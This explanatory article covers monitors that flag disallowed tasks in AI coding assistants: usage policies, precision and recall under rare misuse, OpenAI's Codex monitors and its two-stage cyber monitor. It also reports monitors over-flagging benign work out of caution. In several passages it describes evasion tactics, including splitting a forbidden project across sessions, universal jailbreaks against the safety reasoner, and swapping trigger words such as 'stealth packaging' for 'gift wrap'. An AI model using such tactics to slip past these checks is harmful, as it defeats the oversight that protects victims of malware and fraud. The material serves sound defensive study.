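# Monitors that flag disallowed tasks in AI coding assistants

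## What these monitors do and how their errors are counted

An AI coding assistant is a program, built on a large language model, that writes, explains and changes software at a user's request. The simplest ones answer questions. For example, a developer pastes in a function that crashes, the assistant suggests a fix, and the developer decides whether to use it. Many current products work as agents. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi, 2026) describes an agent as a language model run in a loop. At each step the model reads the conversation so far and produces either text or a tool call, which is an instruction to another program. That program's output is added to the conversation for the next step. In a coding agent such as Anthropic's Claude Code or OpenAI's Codex, the tools edit files and run commands, and one request can start hours of unsupervised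 work. Anthropic's *2026 Usage Policy update* (2026) describes Claude, the company's model, as having taken on "longer, more independent work" over the past year, and adds examples of how the rules apply to that work.

Those rules make up a usage policy, which a provider publishes to tell customers what they may use its AI system for. A disallowed task is one that the policy forbids, such as writing ransomware or building a marketplace for stolen card numbers on the dark web, the part of the internet that people can reach only through anonymising software. The first safeguard is the assistant itself, which its developers train to refuse such tasks. A monitor is a separate system that reads the assistant's traffic and flags suspected violations.

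A separate monitor can catch misuse that the assistant's own training misses. Pramod and colleagues call that training a brittle layer, because researchers keep finding ways to coax harmful content out of trained models. The assistant also judges little more than the current conversation. A user can split a forbidden project into harmless-looking requests, a tactic known as decomposition, and spread them over several sessions so that none gives the assistant a reason to decline. A monitor can look across sessions, and the provider can adjust it without retraining the assistant. Coding agents have increased the concern. When Anthropic added rules on network attacks to its policy in 2025, it cited its own agentic tools, including Claude Code, and the risk of malware creation and abuse at scale.

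OpenAI's *Cyber Safety*, a documentation page about GPT-5.3-Codex, describes both layers. OpenAI trains the model to refuse clearly malicious requests, such as stealing credentials, and runs automated monitors that look for signs of suspicious activity in other requests. Below, "monitor" always means the kind that looks for misuse by users, unlike the monitors in AI control, a research field concerned with agents that act against their own users.

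### What the usage policies forbid

OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), in the version effective from 20 November 2026, bar using its services for "illicit activities, goods, or services" or to destroy, compromise or breach another's system or property, including through "malicious or abusive cyber activity". Separate clauses bar fraud and scams, and circumventing the company's safeguards. None of these clauses includes a definition or an example.

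Anthropic's *Usage Policy* (2026), effective from 12 November 2026, is longer and more specific. It applies to anyone who sends inputs to the company's products, including through Claude Code. One clause forbids illegally producing, acquiring, selling or distributing controlled substances, and another forbids facilitating the production or distribution of "counterfeit or illicitly acquired goods". Users also may not "create or distribute malware, ransomware, or other types of malicious code". Separate clauses forbid tools for denial-of-service attacks (flooding a server until it fails), tools for managing botnets (networks of hijacked machines), and automated tools for breaking into many systems without authorisation.

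Neither policy names dark web marketplaces, but both forbid them because of what they sell. The code for one would look much like the code for any online shop, with a catalogue, a payment system, vendor accounts and a way to settle disputes. Security tools raise the same difficulty. Building a port scanner, a program that checks which network connections a machine will accept, is a dual-use task because administrators and attackers both use scanners to find weak points. Anthropic's policy expressly permits security research on systems that the user owns or has the owner's permission to test, but the code doesn't show whether either condition is met. In a post on the safeguards of its model Claude Fable 5, Anthropic writes that context separates legitimate from harmful security work, meaning who is doing it and under what authorisation. A monitor has to infer both from indirect signs, which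 depend on what its designers give it to read.

### What a monitor reads, when it runs and what a flag triggers

Pramod and colleagues break a monitor down into a view (the part of the record it receives), a cadence (the points at which it runs) and a scoring function (which rates how suspicious the work looks). In their experiments, scores run from 1 to 10. The operator sets a threshold, and the monitor flags any task that scores at or above it.

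A language model usually does the scoring. A prompted monitor is a general model with written instructions to judge whether a task breaks the rules. A classifier is a model trained to sort inputs into categories, here permitted and forbidden. Developers can change a prompted monitor just by rewriting its instructions. A classifier needs training examples, but a small one uses little enough compute to run on every request.

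The user's request is the easiest thing for a monitor to read. It is short and arrives before any work starts, but it contains only what the user chose to write, and someone who wants a password stealer can call it a backup tool. The assistant's reply shows what the assistant produced. With an agent, the monitor can also check which files it edited, which commands it ran and which sites it contacted. These actions are better evidence of what the software does, but there are far more of them, and most are routine.

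Account history gives a monitor the widest view. Ten ordinary-looking requests over two weeks can add up to a project that no single request reveals. But reading history requires storing what customers send, and some organisations have arrangements under which the provider keeps nothing. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) gives vetted security professionals access with fewer blocks. In return, it requires by default that Anthropic retain their data and that people can review automated flags.

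The timing of a check matters because some harm can't be undone. Pramod and colleagues describe a test case in which an agent drafts a phishing email at message 14, commits to sending it at message 25, collects the stolen passwords, and mails them to the attacker at message 68. A flag at message 25 could still prevent the theft, but by message 71 the data is gone. A flag at message 1 would come before the agent had done anything wrong, and a monitor that flags tasks that early would also interrupt a lot of innocent work. A check before the work begins has the most power to prevent harm but the least evidence, while a check after it ends has the whole record but can only limit what happens next. Providers can run several checks. Anthropic, for example, lists real-time classifiers, access controls, model training and offline monitoring as separate layers for Fable 5.

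Responses to a flag vary just as widely. The system may block the reply, send the case to a human reviewer, or transfer the request to a weaker model. For example, when OpenAI's monitors detect suspicious traffic to GPT-5.3-Codex, they reroute it to the older GPT-5.2. The provider may also act on the account. Anthropic's policy lists warnings and throttling, limiting, suspending or terminating access, while OpenAI's mentions loss of access and a right of appeal.

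These responses require very different levels of accuracy. A developer whose request goes to an older model by mistake gets a somewhat worse answer, but one who loses an account by mistake may lose a week's work, or a business. According to OpenAI's documentation, the company planned to move, in most cases, from safety checks on whole accounts to checks on single requests, partly because it recognised that its identity-verification programme would not suit everyone whom the monitors affected. Designers can also make a flag trigger only a closer look, as in the two-stage monitor that OpenAI described for cyber requests in 2026. A first check that uses little compute runs on all traffic and selects what a more careful check then examines.

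### False alarms, misses and rare events

A false positive is a permitted task that the monitor flags. A false negative is a disallowed task that it fails to flag. Recall is the share of disallowed tasks that the monitor flags, and the false-positive rate is the share of permitted tasks that it flags. Precision is the share of flagged tasks that are disallowed. These fractions have different denominators, so a false-positive rate of 1% means that the monitor flags 1% of permitted tasks, not that 1% of its flags are wrong.

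Lowering a monitor's threshold raises both its recall and its false-positive rate, because it flags more disallowed tasks and more permitted ones. Anthropic's post on Fable 5 describes such a choice. It uses the term "safety margin" for the benign and low-risk requests that the classifiers block out of caution. Anthropic made this margin larger for Fable 5 than for earlier models and said that this results in a higher rate of false positives.

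What counts as an error depends on the rule and the monitor being assessed, so any quoted error rate needs to specify both. Anthropic intended Fable 5's classifiers to block penetration testing, in which a security firm attacks a client's systems at the client's request, until it had better means of limiting access to trustworthy users. Yet its usage policy permits that work when the client has authorised it. Blocking an authorised test is therefore a false positive under the policy but a correct result under the classifier's specification. Anthropic acknowledges this gap in the policy itself, where it tells users that a block does not by itself indicate a violation. The reverse problem affects recall. Fraud without any malware or other cyber element is outside the scope of Fable 5's cyber classifiers, and Anthropic leaves some such topics to separate classifiers. If a cyber classifier lets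 a scam website through, the miss counts against the provider's monitoring as a whole but is weak evidence about that classifier's performance.

Even with a clear standard, a good monitor can produce mostly false alarms, because disallowed tasks are rare. Suppose users send an assistant 1,000,000 tasks, of which 100 are disallowed. A monitor with a recall of 90% flags 90 of those 100. If its false-positive rate is 1%, it also flags 9,999 of the 999,900 permitted tasks. Reviewers then receive 10,089 flags, of which 90 are correct, so the monitor's precision is about 0.9%.

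| False-positive rate | True flags | False flags | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 90 | 9,999 | 0.9% |
| 0.1% | 90 | about 1,000 | about 8% |
| 0.01% | 90 | about 100 | about 47% |

Cutting the false-positive rate tenfold, to 0.1%, still leaves about eleven false flags for every true one. For half the flags to be right, the monitor could afford to flag only about one permitted task in 11,000. The general relation, with prevalence standing for the share of all tasks that are disallowed, is:

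precision = (recall × prevalence) ÷ (recall × prevalence + false-positive rate × (1 − prevalence))

When prevalence is very low, better recall hardly increases the share of flags that are correct. In the example, raising recall from 90% to 100% adds ten true flags to ten thousand. Almost all the improvement has to come from a lower false-positive rate or a second check of the flagged cases.

The same relation explains why precision measured on a test set is a poor guide to precision in use. Test sets often contain a large share of harmful cases, since researchers build them to study harm. Pramod and colleagues therefore avoid the F1 score, which combines precision and recall, and report recall at a false-positive rate below 10%. This allows fair comparison between monitors, but a rate of 10% would be far too high for a busy coding service, because the monitor in the invented example would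 flag nearly 100,000 permitted tasks. The comparison with that example is loose, since Pramod and colleagues count whole conversations rather than tasks. Still, a monitor that does well at 10% may do much worse at the lower rates a provider can tolerate.

The figure of 100 disallowed tasks in a million is an assumption, and precision depends heavily on it. With 10,000 disallowed tasks in the million, and the same monitor at a false-positive rate of 1%, precision would be about 48%. Public evidence on the true figure is thin. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says Misuse Enforcement May Weigh on Revenue Growth* (2026) reports an estimate from Anthropic's stock-market filing that customers whose use broke its rules brought in 5% to 7% of revenue in the first nine months of 2026. Nobody can convert this into a share of tasks, because a customer who breaks a rule once may also send thousands of permitted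 tasks. Still, it is large enough to suggest caution about assuming that every kind of violation occurs in only one task in ten thousand.

### Why missed tasks are harder to count

False positives leave evidence because the affected users can report them. Developers tend to complain when a mistaken block holds up their work, as SC Media reported of Claude Code users in April 2026, and OpenAI's documentation gives users a command for reporting rerouting they think is wrong. People who lose accounts can appeal. Anthropic (2026) reports 11.4 million banned accounts, 398,000 appeals and 42,000 overturned bans for January to June 2026. These numbers cover every kind of violation, including breaches of the company's regional restrictions, so they don't measure the accuracy of coding monitors in particular.

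They are also hard to interpret, although overturned bans can at least be counted. These come to about 0.4% of all bans and about 11% of appeals. Neither figure is the false-positive rate, which is the share of accounts that broke no rule but were banned anyway. The 0.4% figure probably understates the share of bans that were wrong, since some innocent users never appeal. The 11% figure may overstate it, because innocent users presumably appeal more often than guilty ones.

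False negatives leave no such record, because nobody reviews the tasks that the monitor passed over, and a user who gets working ransomware does not report the error. Anthropic publishes figures for bans and appeals but no estimate of how many violators it missed. Without that estimate, even a large change in the number of bans is hard to interpret. Anthropic (2026) had banned 1.45 million accounts in the last six months of 2025, so the number of bans rose nearly eightfold in half a year. The increase could mean that more people broke the rules, that the company caught a larger share of those who did, or that it banned accounts on weaker evidence.

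One remedy is to have people review a random sample of unflagged tasks. This requires no assumption about what the misses look like, but it takes many reviews because disallowed tasks are rare. In the invented example at a false-positive rate of 1%, the 989,911 unflagged tasks include ten disallowed ones. Reviewers who read 10,000 unflagged tasks at random would have about a 10% chance of finding any of them. If they found none, they could say with 95% confidence only that missed tasks made up less than about 0.03% of the unflagged traffic, or just under 300 tasks. A monitor that caught 90 disallowed tasks and missed 300 would have a recall of 23%, so the reviewers still could not tell whether the monitor was excellent or poor. They can do better by sampling more heavily among tasks that scored just below the threshold and weighting the results to correct for it, although this helps little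 with disallowed tasks that scored far below the threshold.

Staff can estimate recall without searching real traffic for violations. They write disallowed tasks, send them through the live system and count how many the monitor flags. Two hundred such tasks give a usable estimate in a day. The estimate may not hold for real violators, who may phrase things differently, work more slowly or know which words to avoid. Pramod and colleagues expect benchmark results to overstate real safety because an actual adversary can always be more inventive than the people who wrote the test. Companies can use bug bounties to get outsiders to look for weaknesses too. Anthropic, for example, pays researchers through the platform HackerOne to find weaknesses in its classifiers. A successful submission shows that there is a way past the monitor, but not how many people have used it.

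A provider can also estimate how many disallowed tasks the monitor misses by running a second detector over the same traffic and comparing the catches. Biologists estimate fish populations in a similar way, by marking one catch and counting the marked fish in the next. In another invented example, after human reviewers remove the false alarms, the monitor has caught 90 disallowed tasks and the second detector 60, with 54 caught by both. The second detector therefore found 60% of the monitor's 90. If it also found 60% of all disallowed tasks, there were 100 in total, and the monitor missed ten.

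The inference holds only if the two detectors fail independently. Two language models working from the same written policy are likely to miss the same well-disguised requests. If the monitor had also caught 59 of the second detector's 60 catches, the calculation would give a total of about 92 and suggest one or two misses, however many tasks both had missed. A better second detector uses different evidence, such as complaints from victims, malware samples recovered by security firms, or payment records that link accounts.

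## OpenAI's first monitors for Codex, 2025

OpenAI launched Codex in May 2025 as a coding agent that ran in the cloud. The agent worked on each task a user submitted in a container, an isolated environment that held the user's code. Its model, codex-1, was a version of OpenAI's o3 that the company had adapted for software engineering. OpenAI released a system card with the launch, which is a developer's description of a model's risks and safeguards. The *Addendum to o3 and o4-mini system card* (2025) briefly describes two monitors that OpenAI had built for Codex.

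### What the system card discloses

The first, which OpenAI calls the malware-related prompt monitor, is meant to detect "user attempts to generate disallowed malware-related content". OpenAI labels it a "prompted classifier", which appears to be a prompted monitor in the sense used here. The second, the disallowed task monitor, is also prompted and "flags whether a given user task or prompt violates our policies". OpenAI's example of a violation is a request to code a website that sells illegal drugs.

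Both descriptions refer to what the user asks for. OpenAI doesn't say whether either monitor also receives the user's existing code, the agent's commands or the finished changes. This matters because a user can ask Codex to "finish the functions marked TODO" when only the files show what the project is for. A monitor that reads only that request can't tell whether the task is disallowed.

OpenAI presents the monitors as part of a company-wide abuse detection programme, which for Codex includes ongoing monitoring to detect and mitigate harmful behaviour. The card doesn't specify whether a flag stops the task, alerts a reviewer or counts against the account. It also doesn't give false-positive or false-negative rates, or the number of tasks flagged, for either monitor.

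The card's malware figures measure refusals by the assistant itself. The refusal rate of codex-1 was 0.97 on a large set of synthetic malware-related tasks and 0.98 on a "golden set" of test cases written by OpenAI's policy experts. An assistant that refused everything would score 1.00 on both tests, and OpenAI gives no matching figure for permitted tasks that codex-1 refused. It does warn against impeding legitimate work that uses similar techniques, such as low-level kernel engineering (programming the core of an operating system).

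Measuring codex-1's refusals, even perfectly, would reveal little about how well the monitors work. Suppose users make 1,000 malware requests and codex-1 refuses 970. Flagging a refused request can draw attention to a suspicious account, but the user has already failed to get the malware, so the monitor can prevent harm only in the 30 cases that codex-1 accepts. A monitor that flagged 950 of the 1,000 requests would have 95% recall even if it missed all 30. Missing all of them would be extreme, but a request disguised well enough to get past codex-1 may well get past a monitor that processes the same text.

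As a third safeguard, the container had no internet access while codex-1 was in control, so the agent itself could not flood a server or break into a remote machine. But the user could still run the finished code elsewhere. To prevent that, a monitor would have to flag the task before the user received it.

### The monitors in later system cards

OpenAI names neither monitor in its next three system cards for Codex models. The September *Addendum to GPT-5 system card* (2025), which covers GPT-5-Codex, mentions only "additional monitoring for potential harm" among its cybersecurity safeguards. OpenAI may have kept both monitors, since it writes that its approach builds on safeguards already in place. By then, Codex also ran on users' own computers, and cloud users could give the agent internet access for a particular project. The container therefore no longer ruled out online attacks in every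 case, so OpenAI had to rely more on its other safeguards.

The September card keeps the drug website as an example of a task the model is trained to refuse. It reports a refusal rate of 1.00 on the golden set and omits the synthetic test. OpenAI doesn't give the number of cases in the golden set, so the improvement from 0.98 could reflect one case in 50 or ten in 500.

Another pair of results shows how much such scores depend on the test. In May, o3 scored 1.00 on OpenAI's standard test for non-violent illicit requests, which checks whether the model avoids producing disallowed content. By September the company had moved to harder conversations because models were scoring close to the maximum on the old tests, and o3 scored 0.717 on the new set and GPT-5-Codex 0.858. These conversations aren't coding tasks, and OpenAI explained in November that it had built the set around cases its models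 handled badly, so the lower scores don't represent performance on ordinary traffic. A recall figure for the disallowed task monitor would still need the same scrutiny, because easy test requests could make a weak monitor look excellent.

OpenAI gave that November explanation in its *GPT-5.1-Codex-Max System Card* (2025), where it also mentions "scaling up our monitoring and enforcement pipeline" but gives no error rates for the pipeline. The golden-set score is again 1.00, but the wording about the drug website is more cautious. OpenAI wrote in the earlier cards that its existing training data "already lead to refusals" of such requests, but in this one that the data "are intended to lead to" refusals. It gave no reason for the change.

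OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5.2 System Card* (December 2025) drops the drug website too. It repeats the sentence about the company's pipeline but replaces the malware golden set with a test of compliance with OpenAI's cybersecurity policy. The new test covers malware, credential theft and attacks that chain several weaknesses together, none of which is involved in selling drugs online. The addendum also acknowledges that the model is slightly less helpful on high-risk dual-use requests, which a refusal rate on malware tasks would not show. The monitors that OpenAI described for GPT-5.3-Codex in 2026 also target suspicious cyber activity, so the company's only account of the broader disallowed task monitor is still the single sentence from May 2025.

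### A dark web marketplace as a test case

A request for a website that sells illegal drugs is easy to judge because it names the drugs. The following invented example is harder. Suppose a user wants Codex to build a dark web marketplace from four parts:

- listings, which every online shop has;
- escrow, which holds a buyer's payment until the goods arrive, as some freelance platforms do;
- anonymous hosting as an onion site, which visitors reach through the Tor network and which hides the server's location;
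- cryptocurrency payment, which some ordinary merchants accept.

Writing the code for each part is lawful, so a monitor that judged the four parts separately should pass them all, and the marketplace would get built. The project is disallowed because its stated purpose is to let vendors sell illegal goods.

If the user asks for "an onion site where vendors can list cocaine and stolen card numbers", the request alone justifies a flag. A few such requests may come from novelists or police trainers, but a reviewer can deal with those. A request such as "Build an anonymous shop with escrow that keeps no customer records" is ambiguous, because it could come from a drug seller or from a bookseller whose customers live under censorship.

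The monitor should rely on evidence that is much more common in disallowed projects than in permitted ones. Suppose that 1,000 users ask for an anonymous shop with escrow, and 50 of them plan to sell drugs. Without other evidence, the chance that a given request is disallowed is 5%. Now suppose that 45 of the drug sellers and 190 of the 950 lawful users want payment in Monero, a cryptocurrency that hides who paid whom. Flagging every shop that takes Monero would produce 235 flags, of which 45, or 19%, would be correct. That might justify a closer look but not a block. Suppose instead that 30 of the drug sellers and only two of the lawful users want a menu of packaging that hides a parcel's contents from customs. Flagging on that feature would produce 32 flags, of which 30, or 94%, would be correct, but it would miss the other 20 drug sellers.

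Several weak signs don't necessarily add up to a strong one. Someone who cares about privacy for lawful reasons is likely to want an onion site, Monero and minimal records together, so a monitor that treated these as independent evidence would greatly overestimate the likelihood of misuse. Stronger evidence tends to be in the project's files, such as sample products for testing, category names, vendor rules, or a refund policy for parcels that the police seize. Someone with a bad purpose can leave these details out of a request more easily than out of a working marketplace.

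Permitted projects can look similar to disallowed ones. A newspaper may want an onion site so that readers can get around censorship and sources can send documents safely. The site might take donations in cryptocurrency, but it has no vendors or goods, so a monitor should give the anonymous hosting very little weight. A research crawler is harder to judge. A criminologist who studies drug prices might ask for a program that visits dark web markets and records their listings. The request and the code would be full of drug names, market addresses and references to escrow, and a monitor that relied on vocabulary would flag them with high confidence. But the program only reads what others have posted, and nobody can use it to place an order or take a payment. If the user later asked for a checkout page to go with the collected listings, that would be a good reason to flag the project.

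A participant in the discussion under *Distinguishing misuse is difficult and uncomfortable* argues that a wider definition of misuse requires wider context. A rule against malware can sometimes be applied to a single file, but applying a rule against selling illicit goods usually requires knowing what the whole project is for. Another participant notes that intent is easier to guess from a request for a whole app than from a request for one line of code. This helps a user who splits a project into separate requests, such as asking for the escrow on Monday and the onion hosting on Thursday. It also suggests checking projects like the ambiguous shop again as their files accumulate, since blocking all 1,000 requests at the start would stop 950 lawful projects.

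### Why OpenAI might prompt a general model

OpenAI doesn't explain in the May card why it chose prompted monitors, but it gave relevant reasons when it released gpt-oss-safeguard, a model that classifies content according to a policy its user supplies. *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* explains that a traditional classifier is trained to infer a safety policy from examples labeled safe or unsafe, without being given the policy itself. Gathering enough examples takes time and money, and changing the policy means retraining the classifier.

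A model that reads the policy avoids both problems. Neowin's *OpenAI unveils new open-weight models for AI safety* reports that OpenAI recommends this approach in four situations: when a harm is new or changing, when the subject is too nuanced for a small classifier, when developers have few examples, and when speed matters less than a good, explainable judgement. All four plausibly applied to Codex at launch. OpenAI had no past misuse of Codex from which to collect examples, and the monitor had to cover every kind of disallowed task. A one-second delay matters little when a coding task takes many minutes.

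Written instructions are easy to revise, which also suits the way OpenAI releases models. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s gpt-oss-safeguard enables developers to build safer AI*, OpenAI often launches new models with stricter policies, then adjusts those policies as it learns how people use the product. For example, if the Codex monitor kept flagging research crawlers, staff could add a sentence about crawlers to its instructions that day.

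In *Technical report Research Preview of gpt-oss-safeguard*, OpenAI acknowledges that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of high-quality labelled samples can still do better than gpt-oss-safeguard, its policy-reading model, which can also need a lot of time and computing power. The report also compares the model with GPT-5-thinking, a general model, on two public sets of moderation examples. The smaller version of gpt-oss-safeguard had F1 scores of 82.9% and 79.9%, and GPT-5-thinking had 79.8% and 81.0%. Neither set tests coding projects.

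### Prompted models against trained classifiers

A few months before the Codex launch, Mariaccia, Segerie and Dorn (2025), in *The Bitter Lesson of Misuse Detection*, tested how well general models detect harmful requests. Their short prompt contained no policy and asked only for a 1 if the request was harmful and a 0 if it was benign. They compared the results with those of specialised safeguards on the market. The table gives some of their results for 30 direct requests about malware and hacking and for 330 benign prompts on any subject.

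| System | Type | Malware and hacking requests flagged | Benign prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | prompted general model | 100% | 6.2% |
| GPT-4 | prompted general model | 96.7% | 1.5% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | prompted general model | 96.7% | 11.5% |
| DeepSeek V3 | prompted general model | 90.0% | 0.7% |
| NeMo | safeguard that prompts GPT-3.5 | 93.3% | 18.9% |
| Lakera Guard | specialised safeguard | 90.0% | 10.1% |
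| LangKit | specialised safeguard | 53.3% | 6.3% |
| Prompt Guard | specialised safeguard | 6.7% | 0.6% |
| LLM Guard | specialised safeguard | 0% | 0.0% |

Mariaccia and colleagues concluded that general ability matters more for detecting misuse than specialised training does. Their paper's title refers to the "bitter lesson", the observation that general methods with more computing power tend to beat specialised ones. The comparison put some of the specialised products at a disadvantage, because LLM Guard and Prompt Guard mainly detect jailbreaks (prompts that try to get around a model's safety training) rather than plain requests for malware. GPT-4 may have had an advantage because the researchers had used it for the first round of labelling. They also had no access to the monitors that AI companies run internally, so the study did not test OpenAI's.

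The researchers asked models whether a prompt was harmful and, separately, gave them the prompt to answer. The judgment and the answer conflicted on about 30% of prompts for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and more than half for Mistral Large. In some of these cases, a model answered a request that it had classified as harmful. A separate monitor instructed only to judge requests could therefore catch some of the harmful requests that the assistant answers, even if both run on the same model.

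A commenter on the study's companion post, *The bitter lesson of misuse detection*, objected that prompted models are often too cautious and come up with far-fetched ways a request could cause some small harm. The commenter argued that the study's benign prompts were too mild to expose this. The paper's examples support the criticism, as they include questions about what to do about a snake bite and whether the model has heard of the word "schadenfreude". Even on these mild prompts, Gemini 1.5 Pro flagged more than a tenth of the benign set. A developer's ordinary work includes killing processes, intercepting network traffic and deleting accounts, which gives an overcautious monitor much more to flag.

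The post's Q&A says that in safety-critical settings a missed harm is much riskier than an occasional false alarm. That is reasonable when a flag only leads to a closer look, but it's a weak defence of automatic blocking on a general coding service, where even GPT-4's 1.5% false-alarm rate would wrongly block about 15,000 tasks in a million.

The same commenter objected that a provider using a model to monitor itself would roughly double its computing bill. The authors suggested having a smaller model watch a larger one, which would add about 10%, but they had not tested this. The objection is weaker for a monitor that reads only the request to a coding agent, because the request may be a few sentences long while the agent may read thousands of lines of code to carry it out. A monitor that read the agent's whole record would lose most of that saving.

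Classifiers did much better in a newer comparison. *BELLS-O* (Waibl, Michalak and Mariaccia, 2026) tested 33 systems, with each specialised system tested only on its main purpose. The best classifier, Qwen3Guard, detected 94.9% of plainly harmful requests and flagged none of the 300 benign ones. A prompted general model, gpt-oss-120b, detected 93.5% and flagged 0.3%, and the difference in detection was not statistically significant. The typical classifier was about five times as fast as the typical general model. With only 300 benign requests, Qwen3Guard's true false-alarm rate could still be about 1%.

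The typical general model flagged 14.2% of benign requests written in the style of a jailbreak, against 50.4% for the typical specialised detector. Waibl and colleagues attribute the gap to specialised detectors reacting to the form of an attack rather than the intent behind it. A marketplace monitor that reacted to Tor and Monero would make the same kind of mistake. Waibl and colleagues also found that newer or larger general models mostly raised fewer false alarms, without detecting many more harmful requests. Claude Sonnet 4.6, for instance, flagged 14.4% of the benign requests in these tests, down from 25.6% for Sonnet 4.5. This suggests that over-flagging is becoming less of a problem, but the study doesn't settle whether that is true for coding assistants. Its plain requests exclude borderline cases such as the anonymous shop with escrow, and it covers neither agents nor real traffic.

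Another commenter on the 2025 post proposed a more useful measure: recall on very harmful requests that the assistant answers, at a very low false-positive rate on real traffic. For Codex, this would mean testing the monitors on the malware tasks that codex-1 accepted. Neither study measures this, and OpenAI has not published such a figure.

Providers can also combine the two approaches. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026), by researchers at Google DeepMind, describes probes, which are small classifiers that read a language model's internal activity. The best probes performed about as well as prompted Gemini 2.5 Flash and Pro at a fraction of the cost. When the researchers sent a prompted model only the cases where the probe's result was uncertain, they used that model less than 10% of the time and missed fewer harmful cases than it did alone. Google DeepMind has since put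 probes for cyberattack misuse into production. But the researchers caution that their techniques do little against attackers who adapt to the monitor. For example, a marketplace builder who learned that "stealth packaging" triggers a flag could write "gift wrap" instead.

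## OpenAI's two-stage monitor for cyber requests, 2026

On 5 February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model it treated as High in cybersecurity under its Preparedness Framework, the company's rules for deciding which safeguards a dangerous capability requires. A model counts as High if it removes a bottleneck that limits large-scale cyberattacks. It could do so by running whole operations against reasonably well-defended targets, or by finding and exploiting software flaws that matter in practice. The rating required extra safeguards, including a monitor that checks only for risky cyber work.

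OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) calls the model's High capability rating a precaution. The model was the first to pass OpenAI's thresholds on all three of its cyber tests: professional-level hacking puzzles, real flaws in web applications, and multi-step break-ins on a simulated network. It succeeded at least once in 80% of the network scenarios, against 53% for GPT-5.2-Codex. But it solved none of the challenges in CyScenarioBench, a set of multi-stage attacks from the security firm Irregular, and OpenAI concluded only that it could not rule out High capability. Sam Altman, the chief executive, was less guarded, saying that the model "hits 'high'" (Fortune, 2026).

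### What the monitor looks for

OpenAI sorts cyber work into three main categories. It uses them to train the model, run the monitor and choose accounts for human review. The examples in the table are invented.

| Category | What it covers | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Low-risk dual use | legitimate or educational security work that someone could plausibly misuse | a port scanner for an office network |
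| High-risk dual use | complex exploitation, vulnerability research by agents, large-scale scanning, or attack tools aimed at hardened systems, but without data theft, malware deployment or damage | a working exploit for a flaw in a VPN server |
| Harmful actions | help with unauthorised or destructive acts on other people's systems, such as malware, credential theft or chained exploits | a program that steals saved passwords |

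OpenAI allows low-risk work, restricts high-risk dual-use work to people it has some reason to trust, and forbids harmful actions. The monitor flags the last two categories, so it deliberately flags some permitted work, such as an exploit that a security firm writes to test a client's server with the client's permission.

The monitor's first stage is a small, fast classifier that determines whether content is about cybersecurity. It does not assess harm, so it should pass on both a student's question about encryption and a request for ransomware. In the second stage, a slower model that OpenAI calls the safety reasoner assigns the content to a category, if any fits. The reasoner resembles gpt-oss-safeguard, OpenAI's policy-reading model. OpenAI says the system covers prompts, tool calls and outputs, whereas its descriptions of its 2025 Codex monitors mention only what the user asks for.

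### The published error rates

OpenAI tested the topical classifier on content that resembled real traffic and set its threshold to catch at least 90% of the cybersecurity-related content. It could catch a smaller share of disallowed tasks. Users who disguise a request can hide its topic as well as its purpose, so disguised requests may be over-represented in the content the classifier misses.

OpenAI built a deliberately difficult test set for the reasoner, including jailbreaks that an earlier version of the monitor had missed and borderline cases between high-risk and low-risk dual use. Cybersecurity experts labelled every example by hand. On user prompts, the reasoner had a recall of 77.8% and a precision of 37.1%. On the assistant's responses, it had a recall of 88.8% and a precision of 24.1%, or about three false flags for every correct one. OpenAI wrote that it had accepted lower precision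 to catch as many dangerous interactions as possible.

These are the first error rates OpenAI published for a Codex monitor, but they are hard to apply to ordinary use. The reasoner probably does better on plain requests than on cases OpenAI chose for their difficulty, but its precision would probably fall in real traffic, where risky content is rarer. The figures also count every flag on high-risk dual-use work as correct, so precision for disallowed tasks alone, the measure used in the earlier sections, would be lower still.

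The card gives no false-positive rate, and readers can't calculate one without knowing what share of the test prompts were risky. The published figures would imply that the reasoner flagged about 15% of the non-risky prompts if 10% of the test set was risky, or 33% if 20% was. Estimating how many risky prompts the two stages catch together also requires an assumption. If the topical classifier forwarded 90% of risky prompts and the reasoner caught 77.8% of those, the whole system would catch about 70%.

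OpenAI also paid people to attack the reasoner. In 2,151 hours, testers looking for gaps in its coverage submitted 279 reports, and expert labellers confirmed 132 as false negatives. These figures can't be used to estimate recall, because nobody counted the attempts the reasoner caught. Another group spent 1,375 hours looking for universal jailbreaks, which are single methods that work on many forbidden requests. They found six that worked on all the test requests. OpenAI took the results as evidence that getting past the reasoner requires a lot of effort.

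The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, needed only about ten hours to write a universal jailbreak that fitted into one message. With 200 attempts at each request, the jailbreak succeeded at least once on 77.8% of a set of forbidden cyber requests, even with the reasoner set to block. (The match with the recall figure above is a coincidence.) A real attacker who tried 200 times would probably set off many flags. OpenAI relies on this when it argues that users who get past the model's defences still face detection and account enforcement.

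### What a second stage does to false alarms

The earlier invented example shows why a provider would want two stages. In it, a monitor with a 1% false-positive rate checked a million tasks, 100 of them disallowed, and flagged 90 of the disallowed tasks and 9,999 permitted ones. Suppose the provider then runs a more careful check on all 10,089 flagged tasks, which keeps the flag on 95% of the disallowed ones and 5% of the permitted ones.

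| | Disallowed tasks flagged | Permitted tasks flagged | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| After the first check | 90 | 9,999 | 0.9% | 90% |
| After the second check | about 86 | about 500 | about 15% | about 86% |

Precision rises sixteenfold, while recall falls by less than five percentage points. The careful check processes only about 1% of the traffic, so it can use far more computing power per task than a check on all traffic could. But it can't recover the ten disallowed tasks that the first check missed, so OpenAI wants high recall from its topical classifier.

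The calculation assumes that the careful check removes 95% of the false alarms it receives. Measuring this rate on ordinary permitted tasks would overestimate it, because the careful check receives only tasks that the first check has already flagged. If both checks make the same mistakes, the second removes fewer false alarms. If it removed 80% instead of 95%, about 2,000 permitted tasks would stay flagged and precision would be only 4%.

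It also assumes that the first check forwards just 1% of permitted tasks. OpenAI's topical classifier selects by subject, so the share it forwards depends on how many developers work on security. If 5% of permitted tasks were about cybersecurity and the classifier forwarded them all, the reasoner would receive about 50,000. If it flagged 5% of those, there would be 2,500 false flags and precision would be about 3%. For precision to reach 15%, the reasoner could flag only 1% of the permitted tasks it received.

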